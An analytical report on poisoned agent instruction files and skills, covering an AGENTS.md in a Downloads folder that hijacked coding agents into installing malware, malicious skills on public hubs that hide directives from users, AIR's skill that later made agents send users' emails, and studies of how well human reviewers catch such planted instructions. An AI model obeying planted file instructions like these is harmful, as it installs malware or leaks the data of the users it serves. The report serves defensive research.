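Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The file was in the Downloads folder, where someone had started a coding agent, and it contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious package. The security company's monitoring blocked the installation before any code ran (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The company couldn't determine how the file had reached the folder, but it showed that a website could have put it there without the user clicking anything.

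Nobody contributed this file to a shared project, so no maintainer or hub had a chance to catch it. The case is mainly evidence of what happens when an agent reads such a file without review. In the company's tests, OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) cautions that the figures come from the company itself, which sells monitoring for agents.

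Another report from that month, Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026), mentions that the security company JFrog had found 42 repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files. The remark is second-hand, in a post about Workloft's own scanner, and doesn't specify whether strangers got the files into other people's projects or the attackers set up the repositories themselves. What can be concluded about review from the number depends heavily on which of these happened.

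### How 98,380 skills became 157

People found the cases so far by chance. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched systematically. In January 2026 they collected every skill they could find on skills.rest and SkillsMP, two hubs that index skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them. They then narrowed the collection in stages.

| Stage | skills.rest | SkillsMP | Total |
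|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 25,187 | 73,193 | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 814 | 3,473 | 4,287 |
| Showed a warning sign when run | not given | not given | 762 |
| Confirmed as malicious | 21 | 136 | 157 |

The team began with 14 patterns from known attacks, such as collecting passwords or downloading and running outside code. They used a program to search scripts and SKILL.md files for these patterns. Harmful prose varies too much for a fixed search, so they also used a language model, GPT-5.2, to check the instructions for attempts to override the user, hidden directives and manipulation of the agent.

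A match is only weak evidence that a skill is malicious, since many legitimate skills use passwords or contact outside servers. The team therefore ran all 4,287 candidates in isolated containers containing fake credentials. They started each skill several times with different inputs, stopped it after 60 seconds, and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls. They kept a skill for review if, for example, it sent a fake credential to an outside server or contacted an address that its documentation didn't mention.

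Two of the researchers then independently reviewed all 762 remaining skills. Each read the logs, inspected the code, compared the skill's behaviour with its documentation, and gave a verdict with a confidence rating from 1 to 3. A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers judged it malicious with a confidence of at least 2. The paper reports 94.5% agreement and nine disagreements, which the reviewers settled by looking at more evidence. (These figures are inconsistent if both describe the 762 skills, because 5.5% of 762 is about 42.) Most of the 605 skills not counted as malicious were legitimate tools for security-related work, such as credential managers.

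Liu and colleagues consider their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. They examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and classed 1.9% as missed attacks. At that rate, the unconfirmed candidates would include about 78 more malicious skills, and the later stages would have caught roughly two thirds of the malicious candidates. A further 93.2% of the sample contained what they call dormant triggers, which did not activate within 60 seconds. They did not establish how many of these were malicious. If most were, the true total would be in the thousands. The estimate also excludes the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, which the team classified as likely benign.

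The count of 157 may also be too high. Yang and colleagues re-examined these skills and confirmed only 95, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.6% precision that Liu and colleagues report from a test on 300 labelled skills. Liu and colleagues also cite the hubs' removal of all 157 as independent validation. This evidence seems weak to me, because a hub has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malware.

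One publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills from a single template, each impersonating a different brand. Of the 632 problems that the team labelled, 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code, so a reviewer who reads only the scripts would miss most of them. Names and file sizes did not help to identify malicious skills. In 115 of the skills, the team found behaviour that nobody could have inferred from the documentation, and they recommend comparing behaviour with documentation as the most productive check. One malicious skill was a copy of a legitimate skill of nearly 500 lines with three lines added, which a reader could easily miss but a comparison with the original would show immediately.

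### Why the published counts differ

Security companies produced several other counts during the same weeks, and the counts differ by a factor of up to a hundred. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a count by Bitdefender. The count of 1,184 comes from Antiy's *ClawHavoc*.

| Source | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on two hubs, January 2026 | Skills that two reviewers confirmed after running them | 157 (0.16%) |
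| Koi, first count | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Skills judged malicious in an audit | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | The same, after more scanning | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| OpenSourceMalware | ClawHub, early February | Skills from seven accounts | 386 |
| Antiy | ClawHub, to 5 February | Packages tied to 12 accounts | 1,184 |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | Skills with malicious payloads | About 17% |

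Koi found a higher rate of malicious skills than Liu and colleagues mostly because of one campaign, ClawHavoc. Without its 335 skills, Koi's audit has 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the 0.16% on the other two hubs. The percentage of malicious skills on ClawHub in February 2026 therefore mainly reflects how many copies a few accounts had uploaded by the day of the count.

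The date matters for the same reason. Snyk, another security company, says the campaign OpenSourceMalware documented involved more than 30 skills, while OpenSourceMalware's updated page lists 386.

The sources also define their counts differently. OpenSourceMalware counted by account, and its total includes at least one skill, tesla-skill, that it lists as not malicious in its own table. Antiy counted packages, which may include several versions of one skill. Counts of flagged skills are even higher. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier study that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky and a Cisco scanner that rated 10.7% as critical, but neither checked whether the skills' authors meant harm.

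Koi, Snyk, Bitdefender and Antiy all sell security products, and Koi's report introduces one for checking skills, so high counts are good advertising for them. The counts may still be right, and Koi published the names of all 341 skills so that others could check. But a hub operator estimating how many malicious skills to expect should start from the confirmed cases and treat large campaigns separately.

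### What case reports leave out

Case reports include only the malicious items that somebody caught, so they can't be used to calculate recall, however many there are. The Paperclip clones were up for about three weeks, but an average time to discovery across known cases would likewise leave out every malicious skill that nobody has found yet.

Case reports also favour checks by security companies, which have good reason to publish the malware they find. A maintainer who closes a suspicious pull request usually has no reason to write about it. None of these cases features a human reviewer who caught a malicious instruction before it took effect. Human reviewers may rarely catch them, or they may rarely write about it when they do.

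Most of the attackers in these reports moved quickly. They uploaded hundreds of near-identical skills or turned a clone malicious within days, and both are easier to notice than a single edit by a trusted contributor. No public case yet resembles the XZ backdoor, but it is too early to be reassured by that, because Anthropic introduced skills only in October 2025. Jia Tan merged the XZ backdoor 28 months after sending a first patch. On the same schedule, an attacker who began contributing to skills the day they launched would not merge a backdoor until February 2028.

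## Deceptive contributions submitted by researchers

Some researchers have submitted deceptive contributions themselves, so they know what a reviewer ought to find and can watch what happens. Two such tests on unsuspecting maintainers are public. In August 2020, two computer scientists sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel, and its maintainers turned down every one. In June 2026, the security company AIR submitted a deceptive skill to a popular skill repository, and the maintainers merged it.

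### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, wanted to find out whether a stranger could plant a vulnerability in the Linux kernel with a small patch that looks like an improvement. They called such a patch a hypocrite commit. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, describes three patches of under five lines each. Each patch addressed a real but minor problem, but Wu and Lu also intended it to create a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

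Wu and Lu planned to email flawed patches to Linux kernel maintainers from an invented identity. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and offer a correct version. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020), they wrote that maintainers agreed in all three cases not to go ahead with the patch, and that no incorrect patch became a commit in any branch of Linux. They concluded that the attack is practical.

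The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, ten people from the kernel community, later checked this account against the public mailing list. Its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) traces five patches submitted under two false names. The university counts four of them as part of the study.

| Sent in August 2020 | Name used | First reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
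| 4 August | James Bond | None | An ordinary fix, sent under the false name by mistake. The maintainer ignored it a few weeks later because developers had recognised the name as false. |
| 9 August | James Bond | After 7 hours | Maintainers rejected it. It copied an earlier bad patch. |
| 20 August | George Acosta | After 7 days | A maintainer merged it. The patch was correct, because the attempt to plant a bug had failed. |
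| 20 August | George Acosta | After 4.5 hours | A reviewer called it incorrect and suggested changes. The sender ignored them. |
| 21 August | James Bond | After 6 days | The maintainer found it incorrect and suggested changes. The sender apologised. |

### What the kernel's reviewers noticed

The mailing list shows that maintainers approved only one of Wu and Lu's patches, although their account implies that maintainers approved all three flawed patches before hearing about the flaws. The approved patch was harmless because its author had misunderstood how that part of the kernel works, so approving it was the right decision. It also became a commit, although Wu and Lu had said that their patches never did. It adds an error message, as does one of the three patches in the paper, and the board found it unclear why the paper presents the change as incorrect.

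The researchers' own department later agreed with the board. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) calls the findings comprehensive except for one missing email address, which belonged to a visiting student. It also says that reviewers stopped all four test patches, but they did not stop the valid one.

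The board concluded that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that the review process had "worked as intended". The first claim is accurate, but reviewers did not always reject a patch because they had noticed its planted bug. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN and sat on the board, wrote in *An update on the UMN affair* (2021), quoted by destinyland in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, that maintainers accepted none of the three buggy patches, "though the reasons for rejection were not always the bugs in question". So maintainers rejected at most two of the three for their planted bugs. A reviewer who sends a patch back over some other fault may well approve a corrected version that still contains the planted bug.

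Luck also played a part. The patch of 9 August resembled a change so notorious among kernel developers that it had inspired a conference talk. It was also signed "James Bond", a name a sensible attacker would avoid. Developers recognised the name as false while reviewing that patch, yet the maintainer who received another patch from "James Bond" on 21 August reviewed it and offered advice. The warning may not have reached this maintainer, or the maintainer may have thought the name irrelevant.

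The same paper contains a larger body of evidence about reviewers, gathered without deception. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs from January 2015 to August 2020 and compared the number that maintainers blocked in review with the number that got through. The baseline catch rate was 56.6%, and the rate for the kind of bug that reviewers missed most often was about 19%. Wu and Lu treat these rates as upper bounds because some of the bugs that got through are still undiscovered.

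The kernel developer Al Viro, commenting under Corbet's article as viro (2021), asked what malicious intent was supposed to add to research of this kind. He wanted evidence that deliberate flaws look any different from honest mistakes. If they look the same, the record of honest mistakes already shows how well reviewers would do, and the undercover test was unnecessary. But an attacker, unlike an honest contributor, can choose the kind of flaw that reviewers tend to miss, so 19% is probably a better guide than 56.6% for a well-informed attacker.

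### The false alarm and the re-review of 435 commits

Most of the trouble over the study came the following spring. On 6 April 2021, another member of the Minnesota group submitted some poor patches from a new bug-finding project to the kernel. Developers who knew about the earlier deception suspected that these patches were deceptive too. On 20 April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, called on his colleagues to reject everything from the university, and the next day he proposed removing 190 patches it had already contributed.

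The new patches were honest work of low quality, so the affair produced at least one large false positive. Pavel Machek, a kernel developer, later pointed out on the mailing list that kernel developers had still been accusing the university of bad faith in late April, and asked whether they owed it an apology. Kees Cook, a member of the board, agreed that the wording had been "sub-optimal" and left the apology to Kroah-Hartman. The ban wouldn't have stopped the original test patches, because they came from Gmail accounts.

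Once tempers cooled, developers re-read the university's patches before deciding what to remove. The board thanks 85 people for helping, and the work took about two weeks. It covered 435 commits:

| Result of the re-review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or removed by other developers | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
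| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Incorrect and removed at the author's request | 1 |

We can learn more about ordinary review from these numbers than from the test patches. Without the obsolete and very old commits, 414 remain, and about 64 of them (15%) were faulty but had passed review. Other developers had already found 25 of these in the normal course of work. Most of the other 39 were found only because dozens of people now had a reason to look. The 39 seem to include the valid test patch, which the board wanted removed only because of its false name.

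That 15% doesn't give the reviewers' recall, because nobody counted the faulty patches they had rejected. The faults were also honest mistakes, and many of the patches dealt with obscure problems. But the 39 show that a flaw can remain in a closely watched project until somebody distrusts its author, and most projects with an AGENTS.md have far fewer than 85 people to call on.

### AIR's skill

AIR aimed its test at people without a technical background, such as marketers and designers. It wrote a skill presented as a way to build a web page with a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, AIR's pull request to a repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills was accepted after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram.

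The text that the maintainers approved relied on an outside page that AIR controlled. The page was harmless at first, but AIR changed it after many people had installed the skill. Agents that followed the new version sent AIR their users' email addresses. AIR designed the skill to do nothing worse. It used the messages to count the agents it had reached and found roughly 26,000, some of them on corporate accounts.

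Every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones on the skills.sh hub. These tools examine the files in a package, and the page wasn't one of them.

Nearly all of this comes from AIR's own account. AIR published the test as *The Story of Skills*, which ends with a pitch for a managed skill marketplace that the company is launching, according to The Hacker News. AIR also sells products that vet and monitor agent add-ons, according to *Partnering with Air* by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company. Sequoia praises AIR's habit of finding a vulnerability, publishing it and then selling the fix. Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the 26,000 agents, the corporate accounts or the claim that AIR could have taken full control of every agent. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* isn't independent confirmation, because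 it repeats the story in much the same words as The Hacker News, with the same warning about the figures.

An outsider could check the pull request, because a public repository normally records when it was merged, who merged it, and any comments. Those comments would be the most useful evidence in the test, but neither outlet names the repository or mentions any reviewer's comments. From their accounts, the maintainer could equally have read every line and followed the link or merged after a glance. The few days' wait doesn't show which happened, because it could reflect careful reading or just a long queue.

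A maintainer who did follow the link would have found ordinary documentation. The only thing wrong at that stage was that the page's address didn't belong to Google, although the tool did, and anyone who checked the owner would have had good reason to ask why. Otherwise there was nothing malicious to find, as with the Paperclip clones on their first day. If the maintainers made a mistake, it was accepting a skill whose behaviour depended on something they hadn't approved. Anthropic's documentation already warns about such skills.

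The figure of 26,000 is an even weaker guide to how much the merge helped AIR. The merge gave the skill the star count of the whole repository, a collection of 156 skills. But AIR also paid for advertisements, and the published accounts don't separate the agents that came from the repository from those that came from Instagram.

### What a field test can show

Participants in a laboratory study know that somebody will look at their reviews. They usually work on an unfamiliar project, with no other patches waiting and no users to answer to. The kernel's maintainers had their usual workload and habits, and some of what helped them, such as remembering a similar bad patch and noticing a ridiculous name, would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. One reviewer took the sender for a beginner and spent time explaining how to do the job properly, which shows how readily a maintainer will help a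 stranger whose patch is wrong.

A field test can also track a contribution after the maintainer's decision. Wu and Lu gave this up for safety, intending to stop every flawed patch before it was merged. AIR kept this advantage, so its test gives at least a rough idea of how far a skill can spread once a maintainer accepts it.

Researchers have less control over an experiment in the field than in a laboratory. In a laboratory, they can give the same change to fifty reviewers, mix in harmless ones, and ask each reviewer afterwards what they saw. In the field, each patch got a single decision from whoever happened to be responsible. If that person rejected it over a different fault, nobody can tell whether they would have found the planted bug too. The experimenters can also be wrong about what they sent, as Wu and Lu were about the patch that turned out to be valid.

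These cases are too few to estimate how often maintainers catch deceptive contributions. Maintainers who caught only 37% of flawed patches would still reject three out of three about one time in twenty, and maintainers who caught 95% of deceptive skills would let a single one through equally often. The results therefore don't even establish that kernel maintainers are better reviewers than the people who merged AIR's skill. A commenter on LWN (2021), tbird20d, similarly doubted that the emails about Minnesota's three patches would reveal much about maintainers in general.

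Pooling the two tests wouldn't help, because the reviewers had different tasks. The kernel patches contained their flaws at the time of review, while the harmful part of AIR's skill was added later. Publication is also selective, since a company selling a security product gains little by announcing that several maintainers rejected its contribution. The press accounts describe one pull request and don't mention whether AIR tried other repositories first.

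Neither test involved a patient attacker like the one who planted the XZ Utils backdoor. James Bond and George Acosta were strangers to the kernel's maintainers, with no record of good work that might have made reviewers less careful.

### The consent objection

Ten days after the conference accepted Wu and Lu's paper, its organisers received a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, from the security specialists Morten Linderud, Santiago Torres-Arias, Sarah Jamie Lewis and René Mayrhofer. They argued that the study had used developers as human subjects, with no sign that an ethics board had approved it. Members of the kernel's core team had told them they had never heard of the study. The four also feared that open source developers would stop trusting academics, and this largely happened the following April.

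Wu and Lu replied that they had studied a process, not individuals, and had collected no personal information. The university's ethics board agreed that this was not human research and issued an exemption, but Wu and Lu had not applied for one before the experiment. They admitted wasting maintainers' time and said they had kept the patches short to limit the waste.

*An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021) says the researchers didn't ask for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout for bad patches. This is a serious difficulty for any test of everyday vigilance, though the letter offers it as an explanation rather than a defence. Two days later, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper because they didn't want to benefit from an improper study or let others take it as a model. Cook thanked them for the apology and for the real bugs the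 group had fixed over the years.

Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued about how serious the offence was. Mayrhofer held that wasted time is a harm like any other, and that research which depends on deception needs close oversight by an independent committee. Another reader, epa, thought it absurd to put a bad patch on the same ethical scale as a medical experiment, and added that employers send staff fake phishing emails without asking each of them. A third, amacater, answered that somebody senior authorises those emails, and that employees have usually agreed to such monitoring as a condition of using the company's systems.

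The phishing comparison seems more useful as a model for future tests than as an excuse for this one. A project's leaders could secretly approve a test after their maintainers had agreed in general terms to receive one at some point. The maintainers would not know which patch was the test, so it would still surprise them. Agreeing in advance might make them a little more alert for a while, but probably much less than a warning that a test was under way. Wu and Lu supported part of this approach in their withdrawal letter, writing that community leaders should know about such work beforehand and approve its goals and methods.

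AIR's test is open to the same objection and went further in one respect. Wu and Lu tried to keep their flawed patches away from users, whereas AIR waited until people had installed its skill and then collected their email addresses. Neither The Hacker News nor The Next Web mentions any agreement from the maintainers or the users. Mayrhofer observed that society holds university research to a stricter standard than private business. This may partly explain why the Minnesota study was withdrawn, while AIR followed its test with a product launch.

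Afterwards, the board asked the university to have an experienced developer check its patches before submission, and promised to write down good practice for researchers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now permit any study of public code, commits and mailing-list posts that meets ordinary ethical standards. Experiments on developers require full disclosure and the explicit agreement of each individual involved, and sending someone a patch counts as interacting with them. A repeat of the Minnesota study would break these rules. A maintainer could perhaps volunteer to receive a flawed patch at some unannounced time in the coming year, though a strict reading of "full disclosure" might rule out even that.

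## Experiments on what human reviewers notice

Participants in controlled experiments on reviewing have agreed to take part, unlike the maintainers in the field tests. Most of these experiments use code. In the experiment most similar to reviewing an agent instruction file, no participant noticed the malicious instructions, but nobody had asked them to look for any.

### Malicious instructions in README files

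*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies README files, which introduce a software project and explain how to install it. An agent that sets up a project reads the README and tends to follow it, so the file works much like an AGENTS.md. The team added instructions that would make an agent leak private data, and gave each of 15 participants three of the altered files. The participants came from a European university, mostly from technical subjects, and all had used READMEs before.

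Kao and colleagues asked reviewers to point out sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. The request didn't mention security because the researchers wanted to know what people notice in everyday reading.

Of the 45 reviews, 24 had no comment hinting at anything abnormal, and another 18 criticised only grammar or awkward phrasing. In the remaining 3, the participant had a vague sense that something was inappropriate or dangerous but did not identify the planted instruction. (One of the published comments objects to a sentence inviting readers to email the project, which looks harmless.)

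With a sample of only 15 people, all of them would miss everything about one time in twenty even if each had an 18% chance of noticing a planted instruction. The wording of the task is a bigger limitation. It put participants in much the same position as a maintainer who skims an edit to AGENTS.md for typos, not one who suspects an attack. Kao and colleagues call security-focused review an important next step, but no published experiment seems to have measured how often people catch a harmful instruction in a skill or an instruction file when they are looking for one.

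The participants also read whole files, whereas a pull request highlights the changed lines. This highlighting should help a maintainer, but how much is again unknown.

### Judgements about skills

Two smaller studies used skills. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven technically experienced reviewers marked pairs of a prompt and a skill description as "approve", "review" or "block". They blocked 91.4% of the pairs containing an open order to pick a certain skill, 2.9% of those that favoured the skill more subtly, and none of the untouched pairs. They marked 29% of the subtle pairs for further review, against 11% of the untouched ones, so they did sense something in the subtle pairs. These texts were meant only to influence which skill an agent would choose, so the figures may not apply to harmful instructions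 inside a SKILL.md.

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes an exercise in which 22 students in two security courses inspected three skills and recommended approving, changing or rejecting each one. The skills were risky but not malicious: one added text to its own instructions for later sessions, one acted without asking for the user's consent, and one kept the agent running after the session ended. All three came with harmless scripts, so the risk was entirely in SKILL.md. The students knew how to review code, and when they found nothing wrong with a script, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe.

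Eleven students also answered surveys. Asked beforehand what they would check before approving a new tool or skill, seven mentioned other people's judgement, such as where the software came from or whether anyone had reviewed it. Only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Even so, six of the eleven already felt able to decide what should happen before someone installs a skill, and all eleven did after the exercise. Wen and colleagues did not collect the students' worksheets as data, so there is no detection rate to compare with this confidence. Still, the habit of stopping at the script is worrying, because Liu and colleagues found that most of the problems in real malicious skills were in SKILL.md.

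### One change, reviewed twice

The experiments on code are larger, and they help explain why people who aren't thinking about security miss so much. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) recruited 146 people online and told them only that the study was about code review. At least three years of professional experience was reported for 105 of them. Each participant read a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations.

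The researchers randomly assigned one of two versions of the change. Both had a security flaw caused by failing to check user input. In one, the code inserted the input directly into a database query, which allowed SQL injection, a standard textbook attack in which an attacker enters database commands where the program expects data. The other allowed an attack with no famous example, in which a user could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative number because the code didn't check the number's range.

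Both versions also contained an ordinary programming bug as a control. If the people who missed the security flaw had mostly missed this bug too, they might not have been trying.

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. They invited anyone who had not found it to look again.

| | SQL injection (80 people) | Unchecked number (66 people) |
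|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Missed it both times | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |
| Found the control bug | 39 (49%) | 37 (56%) |

(These percentages follow from the counts in the paper's tables. A few of those in its text don't match.)

The two groups found the control bug about equally often, and people who found it were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. Lack of effort therefore doesn't explain the difference between 65% and 21%. The two vulnerabilities have the same root cause and need the same kind of fix, but SQL injection also has a pattern that many developers recognise on sight. Participants who caught it mostly said it was common and easy to notice.

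A warning helps most with dangers that reviewers already know. A reviewer who finds a flaw only after a warning presumably already had the knowledge to find it but wasn't using it. By that measure, 13 of the 28 reviewers who first missed the SQL injection did so through inattention, compared with only 7 of the 52 who first missed the unchecked number.

Sixty people missed the flaw even after the warning, and lack of knowledge only partly explains why. After seeing the answer, those who had reviewed the code with the unchecked number cited lack of attention (10 mentions) and a focus on other aspects of the code (9) more often than lack of knowledge (6). Eight had mistaken the control bug for the vulnerability. Some of them may not have looked again, because the second review was optional for anyone who thought they had already found the flaw.

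Such explanations are weak evidence, since people don't always know when their attention has slipped. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people oversee AI agents, 12 participants could describe checking an agent's work less carefully but did not necessarily notice it at the time. The 2021 experiment also had no group that looked again without a warning, so some of the 20 late discoveries may be due to the second look alone.

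### Security instructions and checklists

A follow-up experiment avoided that problem by giving different instructions to different people from the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants to review 160 lines of code for registering users of a web service. The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a certain database error occurred. It also protected passwords with MD5, a method that has been insecure for years.

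Some participants received no special instructions, and the others learned that the researchers were interested in security issues. Two of the instructed groups also had to work through a checklist based on one from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. One group used a general checklist of 22 questions, and the other used a tailored one with only the seven relevant to this code, including those that pointed to the two flaws.

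| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who found the outdated method roughly tripled with instruction, which is still a very large effect for a request that takes almost no effort. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password works at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this kind of mistake.

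Ordinary reviewers probably resemble the uninstructed group. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security as a focus of their reviews. In the 2022 experiment, three uninstructed participants said finding the outdated method wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. A maintainer whose hub or project runs a scanner could easily assume the same.

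Adding either checklist to the bare instruction made no significant difference. Even with a short list that covered the problem, 22 of 41 people missed the logged password. Some participants read the list only after finishing their review or ignored it altogether. Others lacked the knowledge to answer its questions, including one who thought MD5 was a good choice. By contrast, two security engineers who tried the task while Braz and colleagues were preparing the experiment found both flaws before reading the checklist.

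These results suggest that projects should explicitly ask reviewers to look for malicious instructions, and that a long checklist would not help much more. The benefit may fade with repetition, though. Participants received the request only once, for a change that did contain flaws. If a reminder appeared on every pull request, reviewers might soon ignore it, because nearly all pull requests are harmless.

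Making reviewers more suspicious may also produce false alarms. The two experiments had no flawless version of the code, and Braz and colleagues don't report how many imaginary problems people found, so we don't know how often this happens. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) did count such errors in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. Half of their 28 developers reviewed a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code in one pull request, and the other half reviewed them in two. Those with separate pull requests reported fewer imaginary problems but did not find more real ones. Keeping edits to AGENTS.md in their own pull requests might likewise save maintainers some wasted effort without helping them catch more attacks.

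Reviewers also miss many problems when security is their only task. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to find vulnerabilities planted in a web application called Anchor CMS. The developers had relatively little success, and the team concluded that finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers, which can make manual review expensive and impractical. In a survey of later work, *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports that developers can identify certain security issues but that review is not very effective overall.

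The figures for the logged password suggest how many reviewers a project would need. If each instructed reviewer has a 46% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 71% with two working independently and just over 90% with four. With four uninstructed reviewers, at 3% each, it is about 12%, though the 3% rests on a single person and is very uncertain. Real maintainers often see one another's comments and approvals, and a second reviewer who relies on the first adds less than this calculation assumes.

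### From these experiments to a malicious pull request

The flaws in the code experiments resembled honest mistakes. An attacker can choose a less familiar kind of flaw, which should be harder to detect. At first, 65% of participants in the 2021 experiment found the well-known flaw, and 21% found the less familiar one. An attacker can also word an instruction more subtly, and subtler wording had a large effect on the verdicts that Wang and colleagues collected on skill descriptions.

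Malice could also make detection easier because a malicious instruction, unlike a mistake, has to do something for its author, such as send data to an outside address. A reviewer who asks who benefits may notice this. This is only an inference, because none of these experiments compared an accidental flaw with the same flaw in a deceptive contribution. They also didn't test the effect of the contributor's reputation. A patient attacker's good record should make reviewers less careful, but the size of that effect hasn't been measured.

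Malicious content may be easier or harder to notice in prose than in code. A reviewer has to know that MD5 is insecure, whereas anyone can understand an instruction to upload a file, so malicious prose should be easier to catch for people who are looking for it. But prose has fewer well-known attack patterns like SQL injection, and people often correct its style, as many of the README reviewers did, or barely read it. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), 97.4% of 39 participants consented to malicious privacy policies. This probably reflects habit more than judgement, since people routinely accept such policies unread, but reviewers may also accept a long SKILL.md without reading it closely.

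When people weren't prompted to think about security, between 3% and 65% of them found the flaws in code, and none found the instructions planted in READMEs. The people, tasks and flaws all differed, so these results don't show that problems are harder to spot in prose than in code. A fair test would give comparable reviewers the same attack in either a script or a SKILL.md file.

Maintainers have some advantages over experimental participants. An instruction to contact a service that their project has never used should stand out to them. They also have more at stake, which Braz and colleagues acknowledge makes people more attentive. None of the experiments measured either advantage for maintainers.

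Other differences work against maintainers. Every change in the two code experiments contained a vulnerability, while a maintainer may read hundreds of harmless edits before a malicious one arrives, and will probably expect one less and less. Maintainers are also busy. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer reviewing were more likely to find the logged password, and people with longer interruptions were less likely to. These are correlations, and careful people may simply take more time, but the results suggest that a volunteer who fits reviews in between other work will miss more.

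Participants and maintainers may differ more in persistence than in pay, because Braz and colleagues did not pay their participants either. They gave five dollars to charity for each valid response. Of the 472 people who opened the first page of the 2021 experiment, only 146 ended up in the results, and those who stayed were probably more diligent than average. The researchers also excluded anyone who skipped or skimmed the first review. Projects don't filter their maintainers this way, and in the census by Yang and colleagues most changes to instruction files got no substantive review.

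## How changes to agent instruction files are reviewed in practice

Yang, He and Zhou (not the team that tested detectors) conducted the first census of how people review real changes to instruction files. It covers 2,870 pull requests that changed an AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, SKILL.md or similar file, across 2,246 repositories. Only 792 of the pull requests (27.6%) got a substantive review of the instructions.

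### Selecting and coding the pull requests

The team searched an April 2026 snapshot of World of Code, an archive of public code history, and found about 460,000 commits that touched an instruction file. They matched these commits to GitHub pull requests and kept the ones from repositories with more than 100 stars, which left 3,765. They then dropped pull requests that they couldn't fully reconstruct or that had no review comment from anyone other than the author.

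These filters probably make review look more common than it is. If none of the 895 pull requests dropped at the last step had a substantive review, the share with one would fall from 27.6% to 21.0%. Yang and colleagues expect even less review in projects with fewer than 100 stars, which tend to have fewer available reviewers. The sample also excludes commits that developers pushed straight to a project's main branch, because these never had a pull request. However, the selection criteria don't require a change to have been merged, so some of the unreviewed text may never have reached an agent.

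The team next identified the comments that were about the instructions. An inline comment on a line of the instruction file counted automatically, and so did a bare approval of a pull request that changed nothing else. The team used these two rules to classify 91.8% of the 23,651 comments and judged the rest by hand. Two of the researchers then read the relevant comments, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them, and sorted the points raised into 16 kinds of concern. A comment counted as substantive if it raised at least one. The two coders agreed closely on which comments were substantive, with a kappa of 0.918 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

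### From 2,870 changes to 792

| Who commented | Pull requests | With a comment on the instruction file | With a substantive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 882 | 411 (47%) | 242 (27%) |
| AI reviewers only | 484 | 337 (70%) | 194 (40%) |
| Humans and AI reviewers | 530 | 446 (84%) | 353 (67%) |
| Other automated tools only | 257 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
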